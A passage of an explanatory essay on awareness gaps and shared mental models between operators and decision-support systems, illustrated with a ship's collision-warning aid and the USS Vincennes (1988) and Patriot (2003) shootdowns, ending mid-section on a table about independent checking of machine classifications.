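# When operators and decision-support systems see different situations: awareness gaps and shared mental models

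## What it means for a person and a machine to share a picture of the situation

A decision-support system is a machine that gives information or recommendations to a person, the operator, who makes the final decision. Examples include collision-warning aids on ships and programs that flag unusual card payments for a bank clerk to review. The operator acts on a picture of the situation, meaning what he or she believes about it at that moment. The machine's picture consists of the facts it stores about the situation and others it computes from them, and "picture" here does not imply that the machine experiences anything. The two pictures often differ, and a difference that matters to the decision is called an awareness gap.

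Researchers study such gaps mainly within human factors, the discipline concerned with how people work with equipment, and they borrow heavily from research on teams. Researchers in both fields developed their terms for human pilots, ships' crews and military units. Only some of these terms apply easily to machines, and the rest need considerable redefinition.

### Awareness and the knowledge behind it

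Situation awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, published this definition in 1988. She treats the three parts as levels, each depending on the one below it. Her definition remains the usual starting point, for instance in *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies report on military teams of people and AI systems.

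An officer on the bridge of a cargo ship at night has a collision-warning aid, a program that tracks other vessels by radar and sounds an alarm when it computes that one will pass too close. At level 1, perception, she notices the lights of a vessel six nautical miles ahead and one mile to the right of her own line of travel. At level 2, comprehension, she understands that the vessel is heading the opposite way and that the two are closing at 20 knots (nautical miles an hour). At level 3, projection, she expects them to pass one mile apart in 18 minutes if neither ship turns. The aid computes the same result, since six miles at 20 knots take 0.3 hours and the sideways distance stays at one mile. It doesn't sound the alarm because its threshold is half a mile.

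Awareness can fail at any of these levels. The officer may not look towards that part of the horizon. She may see two white lights, one above the other, without recognising a vessel with another in tow. Or she may recognise the tow but not foresee that it will keep the vessel from turning in time.

According to Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, the critical limits on a person's awareness are attention and working memory, the small store in which a person holds facts while using them. A heavy workload strains both. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. A radar program is not affected in this way when a ship's bridge gets busy, so a hectic fifteen minutes can open a gap between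 the operator's picture and the program's even though the program has not changed.

A person interprets the current situation using a mental model, which is lasting knowledge of how a task, a system or a teammate works. The officer knows how far a loaded tanker travels after its engines stop, and she has some idea of what her warning aid can and cannot detect. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022), a review of the research, distinguishes mental models from situation awareness by how long they last and what they are for. A mental model stays in long-term memory whatever the person is doing, and the person can run it like a small simulation to make predictions. Awareness arises only in a particular situation, when the person applies the model to what they perceive.

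Mental models are simplifications, and a false one can still be useful. Andrews and colleagues repeat the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than necessary. They get correct sums, but the habit rests on a mistaken idea of how the device works. A wrong mental model is also harder to correct than a wrong picture of the situation, which a second look at the radar can fix. The model keeps producing wrong pictures, and people tend to hold on to it.

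### What teammates share

Teammates have a shared mental model when their models of the task and of each other are compatible enough for them to predict one another. The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas brought the idea into team research in 1990 to explain how expert crews coordinate with little talking. In early versions, each person had separate models of the task, the equipment, the teammates and the team's ways of interacting. Later work mostly combines these into a task model and a team model. On a ship's bridge, the task models of the officer and the helmsman both include how slowly the ship responds to the rudder. Their team models include the custom that the helmsman repeats each order aloud, so if the helmsman is silent, the officer assumes the order wasn't heard.

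Team awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her own job requires. Shared awareness is narrower and means that all members hold the same picture of the facts their tasks have in common. Suppose a ship's engineer knows that the engine cannot run astern and the officer does not. The team's awareness is deficient even though one member knows this, because the officer would need to know it for an emergency stop. The officer does not need the engineer's bearing temperatures, and a display that showed everything to everybody would bury the facts that each person needs. The National Academies therefore recommend displays tailored to each role, with a way to call up a teammate's view when the work requires it.

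A shared mental model does not guarantee shared awareness. A ship's officer and helmsman may have trained together for years, with closely matching knowledge of the ship and its routines, and still have different pictures of the situation because one was looking at the chart when another vessel turned.

### In what sense a machine has any of this

Andrews and colleagues apply these terms to machines according to what the parts of a system do. The parts that represent knowledge of the outside world, explicitly or implicitly, make up its task model. The test is whether the system produces expectations about its surroundings or teammates that can lead to useful action in advance. By this test, the warning aid has a task model, made up of its formulas for motion and its alarm threshold. It also has a current picture, which is the list of vessels it is tracking and the computed passing distance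 for each.

According to the National Academies, a machine teammate would have to keep three models up to date: one of the task and who is doing what, one of the state of its human teammates, and one of its own performance and limits. They call the last of these self-awareness, meaning only that the machine tracks its performance, not that it is conscious. An aid would have a little self-awareness if it marked its tracks as doubtful in heavy rain. An aid that checked whether the officer had acknowledged an alarm, and repeated it if she had not, would have a rudimentary model of her. Many systems have less than that. Andrews and colleagues write that an AI system built for a specific task generally makes no inferences about the people who use it.

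The relation between a person and a machine is lopsided. Two people can adapt to each other, and for many conventions it does not matter which one they choose as long as they choose the same one. But designers fix much of a machine's behaviour in advance, including its vocabulary of concepts, the commands it accepts and sometimes the order of turns. On these points, the person has a correct set of expectations to learn, so it is useful to assess how accurately her model of the machine matches its actual behaviour.

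Researchers also disagree about where a shared model is located. Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017), in *A Framework for developing and using shared mental models in human-agent teams*, set out a design for artificial agents that draws on how human teams represent the task, the equipment, the team members and their roles. Andrews and colleagues object that the framework treats a shared model as something one teammate has. They argue that a shared model exists where teammates' knowledge overlaps, and that the framework cannot compare what the robot represents about a person with what the person knows. The objection seems right, and it applies well beyond robots. A designer can give a machine a detailed model of its user but will not know whether any of it is shared until someone checks what the user knows.

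Some researchers doubt that people and machines should be described as teams. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers the terms supertools and active appliances, arguing that people who expect a teammate may be misled and disappointed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022) argues instead that team members must depend on each other's work but need not have equal abilities or authority, and notes that military teams have long included animals. The label matters little for a decision-support system, since the person makes the decision either way. Shneiderman's concern about expectations still applies, because an operator who thinks of the aid as a teammate may expect it to report fishing nets in the water, as a human colleague would, even if it has no category for nets.

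### The evidence from human teams

The case for shared mental models rests on studies of people. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 23 such studies, covering 1,363 teams, in a meta-analysis. After a correction for imprecise measures, the correlation between the similarity of members' mental models and their team's performance was .33, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squared, that corresponds to about 11% of the variation in performance.

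The correlation with team process, which covers behaviour such as coordinating, planning and backing each other up, was lower, at .22, and varied widely between studies, depending largely on the instrument. Studies that used rating-scale questionnaires found almost no relation (−.05), while those that mapped how people connect the concepts of their task into a network found a correlation of .31.

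Larger samples gave similar figures for performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, pooled 231 correlations on team cognition, a broader notion that also covers knowing which teammate knows what. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, nearly doubled that database and found a correlation of .35 between team cognition and performance across 7,775 teams. The correlation was .39 for shared mental models and .29 for knowledge divided among members, whereas in the older data divided knowledge had the stronger correlation. Knowledge about the team correlated slightly more strongly with performance (.36) than knowledge about the task did (.30). Cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 12% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 17%.

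Some teams seem to rely on common knowledge more than others. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, found correlations from .22 to .42 depending on the type of team. The highest were for teams whose members differed in traits such as gender or culture (.42) and teams that depended heavily on outsiders (.41). The researchers propose that a common background or a stable boundary can substitute for common knowledge, and that teams with neither have little else to rely on.

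These are all correlations, and the direction of causation is unknown. Teams that work well together may talk more and so come to think alike; DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus treat shared models as both a cause and a product of how members interact. It is also unclear how well the figures apply to an operator working with a machine. Niler and colleagues found the relation stronger where members share authority than where one person decides. An operator with a decision-support system is an extreme case of one person deciding, which would make the human figures too high. But they also found the relation stronger in teams whose members work far apart, and they reason that people in one place catch misunderstandings through frequent contact. An operator and a machine have little such contact even in the same room. When Andrews and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had yet shown a quantitative link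 between shared mental models and better performance in teams of people and AI systems.

### Where gaps come from

The National Academies observe that people and AI systems have very different sensors and sources of input, and probably quite different mental models for interpreting that input. A ship's radar and its officer can therefore detect different things without either malfunctioning. The radar picks up a vessel hidden from the officer by fog, while the officer sees the lamp of a small wooden boat that returns almost no radar echo.

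A person and a machine can have different pictures of a situation, even when both pictures come from one source, because they update at different times. A tracking program may average several radar sweeps before it revises a vessel's course, so an officer watching the vessel's lights can notice a turn before the displayed track bends. She can also miss changes on the display, because she looks at it every few minutes and works from memory in between. The problem grows with software agents that draw up and revise their own plans. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an understanding reached with such an agent may not last, since the plan, the outputs and even the objectives can change afterwards. Theories of team awareness have generally assumed that repeated updating brings teammates' pictures closer together, but Lou and colleagues think it may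 sometimes drive them apart.

A difference in categories is harder to notice, because the officer and the aid can have identical data. The aid may have a single class, "target", with a position, a course and a speed. It then sounds the same alarm for a pilot boat approaching to come alongside as for a freighter on a collision course. An officer who knows about the pilot boat will correctly discount the alarm, but one who does not know that the aid cannot distinguish the two cases may wonder what it has detected that she has missed.

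Designers also build a goal into the aid, in this case a minimum passing distance. The officer wants that distance too, but she also has to keep off a sandbank and arrive with the tide. If a vessel will pass at six-tenths of a mile, the aid does not alert her, and she may still judge the pass too close because she needs the room to turn. The two pictures contain the same facts about the vessel but differ in what those facts mean for the task, so the gap lies at level 2.

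Finally, an attacker may create a gap on purpose. The National Academies warn of attacks that shut down a trusted sensor, which an operator will probably notice, and of subtler attacks that corrupt the data entering the system.

### Who is right, and who can tell

A person can know that the two pictures differ and still not know which one to act on. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the other vessel will pass clear, the person's and the machine's answers can combine in four ways.

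| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | They agree, and the officer acts on a sound picture. | They disagree. She should overrule the aid, and the danger is that she defers to it. |
| Operator wrong | They disagree. The aid can prevent an accident if she takes its output seriously. | They agree, and the comparison gives her no hint of the error. |

At the time, the officer does not know which of these cases she is in. She can see only whether her answer matches the machine's, and only if the display lets her compare them. A mismatch gives her a reason to look again, because at least one answer must be wrong, but a match gives her no such reason, even when both are wrong. If a question has more than two possible answers, she and the machine may both be wrong but give different answers, so she would still see a mismatch.

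Over-reliance is accepting a machine's wrong output when the operator could have recognised it as wrong. For example, an officer over-relies on an alarm if she sees a vessel turning towards her but stays on course because the alarm is silent. Calibrated trust matches the machine's reliability in the case at hand, so it is high for a steel freighter in clear weather and low for a wooden boat in rain. Distrusting every alarm is no substitute, because the officer would also ignore the alarms that would have corrected her.

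### Measuring the two pictures

To score awareness, a researcher needs to know what the situation really was, which is easiest in a simulator. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter pauses the simulation from time to time and asks the participant questions such as how many vessels are within six miles, which of them is turning, and whether it will pass ahead or astern. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record and can score each level of awareness separately.

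The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on self-rating and does not require interrupting the task. In its short form, participants rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U), and the score is U − (D − S). Ratings of 6 for understanding, 5 for demand and 4 for supply give a score of 5. The weakness of self-rating is that an officer who never noticed a second vessel has no reason to lower her rating for understanding. SART therefore comes closer to measuring confidence than awareness. Confidence is still useful to measure, because an operator who is sure of a wrong picture is unlikely to check it.

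Direct questions also have weaknesses. Researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and Andrews and colleagues point out that a question can steer participants' attention to things they had not considered. The answers also don't always reveal what the researcher wants to measure. If a pilot and a co-pilot are asked to predict the next instruction from air traffic control, a wrong answer may come from poor knowledge of procedure or from a missed radio call.

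Researchers dispute how well awareness scores predict performance. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, a critique of that meta-analysis, objects to selecting results by whether they reached statistical significance. Such selection inflates the average effect and makes the claim that awareness predicts performance very hard to refute, because contrary results are left out. SAGAT can still record what a person knew at a given moment, but the criticism weakens the inference from a high score to good performance.

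A machine's picture of the situation is easy to measure when the system stores it in readable variables, as a radar tracker does, but difficult when it is held in a large neural network that nobody can easily read. Andrews and colleagues consider direct, objective questions about the task the most practical method for both people and machines. As of their review, no study had measured both the human and the AI members of a team.

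Such a study would have to record whether each answer is correct as well as whether the officer and the aid agree. Suppose an experimenter stops the simulation, asks the officer ten yes-or-no questions, and reads the aid's answers from its stored values. The officer is right on eight, the aid is right on seven, and both are right on six. That leaves one question on which both are wrong, so they give the same answer to seven. An experimenter who recorded only agreement would report 70% and count the shared error as a success. The psychologist Nancy Cooke, whom Andrews and colleagues quote, made the same point about human teams: "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong".

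The officer and the aid could have had the same scores with a different overlap. If the officer is right on *a* of *n* questions, the aid on *b*, and both on *c*, then both are wrong on *n* − *a* − *b* + *c*, and they agree on *n* − *a* − *b* + 2*c*. If the officer gets eight of ten right and the aid gets seven, *c* can be five, six or seven.

| Both right | Both wrong | Same answer | Officer's score if she settles every disagreement correctly |
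|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

Individual accuracy is the same in every row. As agreement rises, so do shared errors, and the officer has less to gain from comparing her answers with the aid's. In the bottom row they agree on nine questions out of ten, and the aid cannot improve on her score of eight. The count also weights all ten questions equally, although in a real decision some matter more than others. If two of the three disagreements in the middle row concern a vessel far astern and the third concerns the one ahead, only the third is an awareness gap.

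## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct radar data and a crew that believed otherwise

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft by radar since takeoff and recorded a steady climb at speeds that never passed 385 knots. But several crew members believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, speeding up and diving towards them.

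Aegis stored its data on tape, so the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the data with the crew's testimony. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents this comparison minute by minute. The tapes do not cover the console actions of the captain or the two senior officers beside him, so nobody can establish what their displays showed.

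### The last seven minutes

Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before the airliner took off at 10:17 Iranian time. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the US Navy's history office, the two ships had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters after one of the gunboats fired a burst ahead of the cruiser's helicopter. The crew also had reasons to expect an attack from the air. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airport, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

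Aegis detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. Its transponder, a radio device that answers an electronic query with a code, replied in Mode III. Civil aircraft use Mode III and military aircraft can too, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable but found no match because the flight was 27 minutes late.

At 10:20 the operator saw a Mode II reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. The signal was probably genuine but came from another aircraft. His indicator accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not update as an aircraft moved. He had selected the airliner when it was near the airport and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator could still pick up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that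 carried signals unusually far made this easier. Aegis matched only the civil code to the airliner's track.

Another crew member then attached the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens in front of the captain. Anyone who looked up to check the report would have found it apparently confirmed, although the label came from a colleague and not from the radar that supplied the track's position. Aegis could not correct the label because it did not identify aircraft types. The large screens also did not show altitude, so an operator had to select the track and read its altitude from a small text display at his own console.

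| Time | Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data | Altitudes that crew members later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | 8,000 to 9,000 ft |
| 10:22 | 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | 9,000 ft; 10,500 ft |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft; 7,800 ft |
| 10:24 | 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft; 7,800 ft |
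| 10:24 | 8 (impact) | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

At 10:21 Captain Will Rogers told his superiors in Bahrain that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The aircraft passed the 20-mile mark, but Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions typical of a fighter. Shortly after 10:23:45 the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed track data to the commanders, began reporting that the altitude was falling. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the console in front of him. Rogers gave the order to fire at 10:24:05.

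Other sailors had been reading out the correct altitudes in the ship's radio warnings to the aircraft. They gave its height as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 10:22. They were reporting a climb less than two minutes before the captain heard that the aircraft was diving.

The errors persisted after the engagement. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at an altitude between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings. Aegis recorded a speed of 383 knots at impact, or about 441 miles an hour.

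### The reused track number

One explanation for the reported dive is that someone looked up the wrong aircraft. American and allied warships in the region exchanged radar data over a link, using a shared four-digit track number for each contact. Dotterway's (1992) master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, draws heavily on interviews with Rogers and reconstructs what happened to the airliner's number.

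1. Vincennes detected the airliner and numbered it 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides detected the same aircraft and reported it as 4131.
3. The Aegis computer worked out that the two tracks were one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It did this automatically and gave the operators no alert.
4. The destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, gave the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending. A British ship, HMS Manchester, then joined the link and brought that track into the data on Vincennes.
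5. As the airliner came within about 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and answered that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

If this is what happened, the answer was true and the computer had followed its rules. But Rogers meant the aircraft approaching his ship, and the number no longer referred to it. The error was in his mental model of the system, in which an aircraft kept its number. An answer that included the distance would have exposed the mistake, because the jet was more than 100 miles away.

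The tapes support part of this account. At 10:22, somebody at one console called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and moving at 448 knots. These figures are close to the ones Rogers remembered hearing. But a single reading does not show a descent, and nobody recorded the ship's internal voice circuits, so there is no proof that anyone spoke the figures aloud. The captain's question and the operator's answer come from Rogers, who had an obvious interest in how people explained his decision.

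### Stress and expectation

Fogarty's team explained the dive differently, concluding that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps suggested a process called scenario fulfilment, in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit and perceive what they expect. On this view, the tactical information coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking and so misread a display that showed the aircraft climbing.

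His conduct gives the idea some support. He testified that he used every opening on a crowded voice circuit to remind the commanders about the aircraft, and he was reportedly yelling towards the end. The air-defence adviser, who was also handling radio reports to Bahrain, said that data meant little to him because he "reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable. Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

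The US Department of Defense report also contains a more ordinary explanation than distortion. The coordinator may have called out only distances, and his listeners may have taken them for altitudes, or he may have confused the two on his display. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, described the supposed descent as 1,000 feet per mile. A listener would infer exactly that rate by hearing "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet when the speaker meant miles. The coordinator remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles.

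The figure of 7,800 feet, which several witnesses gave, has another possible source. The airliner fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The investigators decided that one supervisor had remembered this fall, and the same may be true of others. The crew of Vincennes also reported 7,800 feet and 445 knots in a message to headquarters that day, before the investigators interviewed anyone, so the witnesses' memories may not be independent.

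### What the record can decide

The wrong track number and the misreadings could explain different reports. Track 4474 disappeared from the system forty seconds after the operator called it up, by about 10:23:40 at the latest. The reports that reached Rogers after 10:23:45 therefore cannot have been live readings of the Navy jet, although they could have repeated what people had heard earlier. Confusion between distance and altitude would explain those last reports. But the radar operator remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles, when the airliner was at 8,400 feet, and witnesses remembered speeds of 445 to 450 knots. Those figures resemble the jet's, and the confusion does not explain them.

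Scenario fulfilment could explain all of these errors, since each made the aircraft seem more like an attacking fighter. But the explanation is too broad to predict that a witness would remember 450 knots instead of 550. It also can't be checked against what the sailors perceived at the time, because no one measured that. The two medical officers arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed.

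Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This does not rule out Dotterway's mechanism, which involves a different number, 4474, that two aircraft carried one after the other. The published recommendations did not address track numbers, but they did include an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder indicator follow a selected aircraft.

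Cox tells the track-number story as fact, but *The Vincennes incident*, an article that re-examined Fogarty's unclassified data, calls it "one possible explanation", and the evidence supports no more than that. It seems likely that the old number introduced the idea of a descent and that misheard or misread distances reinforced it, but confirming this would require the missing voice recordings.

Time magazine reported that cynics in Washington saw the finding that people, not Aegis, had erred as a way to protect an expensive weapon system. But on the main point, the investigators did not rely on Aegis alone. Sailors on USS Sides, using their own radar, had also seen the aircraft climb to about 11,000 feet and had read a civil transponder code.

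### The captain who deferred

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and received much the same data over the link. Her captain, David Carlson, heard the contact described as an F-14 and judged that it was no threat. He explains in the US Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* that the aircraft was slow and climbing, emitted no radar signals, and was within range of his missiles, and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. When he heard Rogers announce that he would fire at 20 miles, Carlson went through the reasons again and reached the same conclusion. Then he thought of the cruiser's Aegis system and intelligence team, and concluded that Rogers "must know something I don't know." He did not radio his assessment.

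Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner, but Carlson said he had decided only that it was harmless. By his account, sailors elsewhere in his control room had recognised the transponder code of a civil flight. They said they had told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it, and Carlson learned of the identification only after Vincennes had shot the aircraft down. He gave this account years later and was a severe critic of Rogers, but the 1988 investigation had already recorded his judgement that the contact was no threat.

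Carlson's deference was reasonable in one respect, since Aegis was the better system, but its data supported his view. He disagreed with the Vincennes crew's beliefs, and from 18 miles away he could not tell those beliefs from the system's output. Asking Vincennes for the altitude might have revealed the difference. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes a letter he published in 1989, in which he regretted that he "did not think to push for a reevaluation" of the transponder signal.

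### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

In Endsley's three-level model, the crew misidentified the aircraft through an error of comprehension. The sailor perceived a real signal but attached it to the wrong aircraft. This led the crew to expect an attack, which was an error of projection. The level of the altitude error depends on which explanation is true. If an operator looked up track number 4474, he perceived the figures correctly, but the crew misunderstood which aircraft they described. If the coordinator misread his display, he made an error of perception caused by a belief about what the aircraft was.

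Sidney Dekker, an accident researcher, doubts that such classification achieves much. In 2004 he and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms like "loss of situation awareness" replace one label with another instead of breaking an event down into its causes. The psychologist John Flach had already warned in 1995 that the reasoning could become circular if investigators infer a loss of awareness from operators' wrong actions and then use that loss to explain the actions. Dekker also objects that investigators, with hindsight, pick out the few facts that turned out to matter and fault people for missing them, although nothing marked those facts as special at the time. The people involved had a picture that made sense to them and did not experience a loss of awareness, so he thinks it is more useful to ask why the picture made sense.

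Endsley replied that researchers can measure awareness without knowing how a task ends, by stopping a simulation and asking questions. Awareness is also distinct from the outcome, since people with good awareness sometimes perform badly and people with poor awareness are sometimes lucky. She also holds that poor awareness has causes in displays, workload and training, which investigators should look for once they find it. In her view, the levels of awareness do not form a strict sequence, because expectations direct what a person looks for. Her account therefore allows for a coordinator whose belief that the aircraft was an F-14 affected how he read its altitude.

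The Vincennes case partly supports both sides. The charge of circularity does not hold for the altitude, because the reports of a descent contradict the tapes and would have been false even if Rogers had not fired. Dekker is right that saying the crew had lost awareness adds little here, because an engineer would not know from that what to change. The fixed transponder setting, the unannounced change of track number and the missing altitude on the large screens are specific things an engineer could change. His point about hindsight also has merit, because Endsley's method relies on questioning people during a task, and the investigators had only memories, some of them apparently formed after the missiles struck.

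The crew might have fired even if they had known the airliner's correct altitude. Aegis reported the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code correctly but could not determine whether it was hostile. A speed of 380 knots was normal for an F-14 on patrol and roughly right for a climbing Airbus. Crowe argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and that the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci went further; the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes him as saying that the errors, even taken together, did not change the picture decisively. But Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

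## Patriot batteries, 2003: a wrong classification and no independent check

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three men aboard the two aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a small crew in a van supervises the system. In both shootdowns the computers' information was wrong and the crews believed it, unlike on USS Vincennes, where the computer had the airliner's altitude right and the crew had it wrong.

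Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the system, writes in his memoir *Patriot Wars* that the designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, where misidentification is more likely.

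### The Tornado

The Tornado, with a pilot and navigator aboard, was the second of a pair of aircraft returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The missile struck it at 17,938 feet at 2:48 a.m. local time, just after it had begun its descent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

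The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The crew would have had no reason to fire at a track that the computer had classified as an aircraft, so the Tornado's safety depended on its classification.

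The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from an identification transponder. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had written them to cover the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield. The British board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the weapons that Iraq was known to have.

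A working transponder would have prevented the mistake. Allied aircraft carried one that answered queries in Mode 4, which was encrypted, and Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code. Ground staff had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The crew did not follow the procedures for returning with a failed transponder because they did not know theirs had failed.

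The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board suspected that the battery's isolation was partly to blame. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have prevented the Tornado from replying in either mode. The missing data link probably mattered more, because a wider view of the air traffic could have shown the crew a friendly aircraft on its way home, whether or not its transponder worked.

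On the crew's screen, a symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track, got no reply, and launched. The British board found that they had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at under ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the board investigated this event and Hawley gives his figure in passing, so the one-minute figure is better supported. The difference matters because the board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held fire.

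### How the crew came to hold the machine's picture

Almost everything the operators knew about the object came from the system that had misclassified it. Their one apparent check was the transponder query, and the lack of a reply must have seemed to confirm that the object was a missile. But the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its reasons for classifying the track as a missile, so an operator who treated the missile symbol and the missing reply as separate evidence was counting the missing reply twice.

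An unanswered identification query was also weak evidence that a target was hostile. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. A crew that knew this would have given less weight to the lack of a reply.

The Army had not prepared its crews to doubt the classification. According to the Ministry of Defence, it trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with more emphasis on recognising generic threats than false alarms. Operational tests had shown over the years that Patriot's computer misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this knowledge never reached operators' training or procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Their mental model of Patriot therefore did not include the kind of error that occurred on 23 March,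 and the symbol on the screen gave them no reason to revise it.

Hawley attributes both shootdowns to automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. He says it leads people to monitor a system poorly and follow its recommendations without thinking. The term fits the Army's training better than it fits the crew that shot down the Tornado, because over-reliance implies that a person could have recognised the error, and this crew had few ways to do so. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that trainees now learn to query the system for evidence for and against its classifications, which suggests that a better-trained crew might have found a reason to wait.

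### What a second opinion is worth

The crew's agreement with the computer did not make its classification any more likely to be true. Suppose that Patriot radars track 4 million friendly aircraft and 1,000 enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board gave this ratio, 4,000 to 1, for the whole war, based on some 41,000 allied flights and nine ballistic missiles. Suppose also that the computer labels every real missile correctly and mislabels one friendly aircraft in a thousand as a missile. (This error rate and those that follow are invented.) It will then label 5,000 tracks as missiles, and 4,000 of them will be friendly aircraft, so a missile label will be right only 20% of the time.

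Now suppose somebody has to confirm each label before the battery fires. An independent checker uses evidence the computer has not used, such as flight plans or radio contact with the pilot, and wrongly confirms one mislabelled aircraft in 20. A dependent checker reads the label off the screen and agrees with it. Both confirm every real missile.

| How the checker works | Missiles confirmed | Friendly aircraft confirmed | Chance that a confirmed target is a missile |
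|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| Copies half, checks the rest independently | 1,000 | 2,100 | 32% |
| Copies a tenth, checks the rest independently | 1,000 | 580 | 63% |
| Checks every label independently | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |

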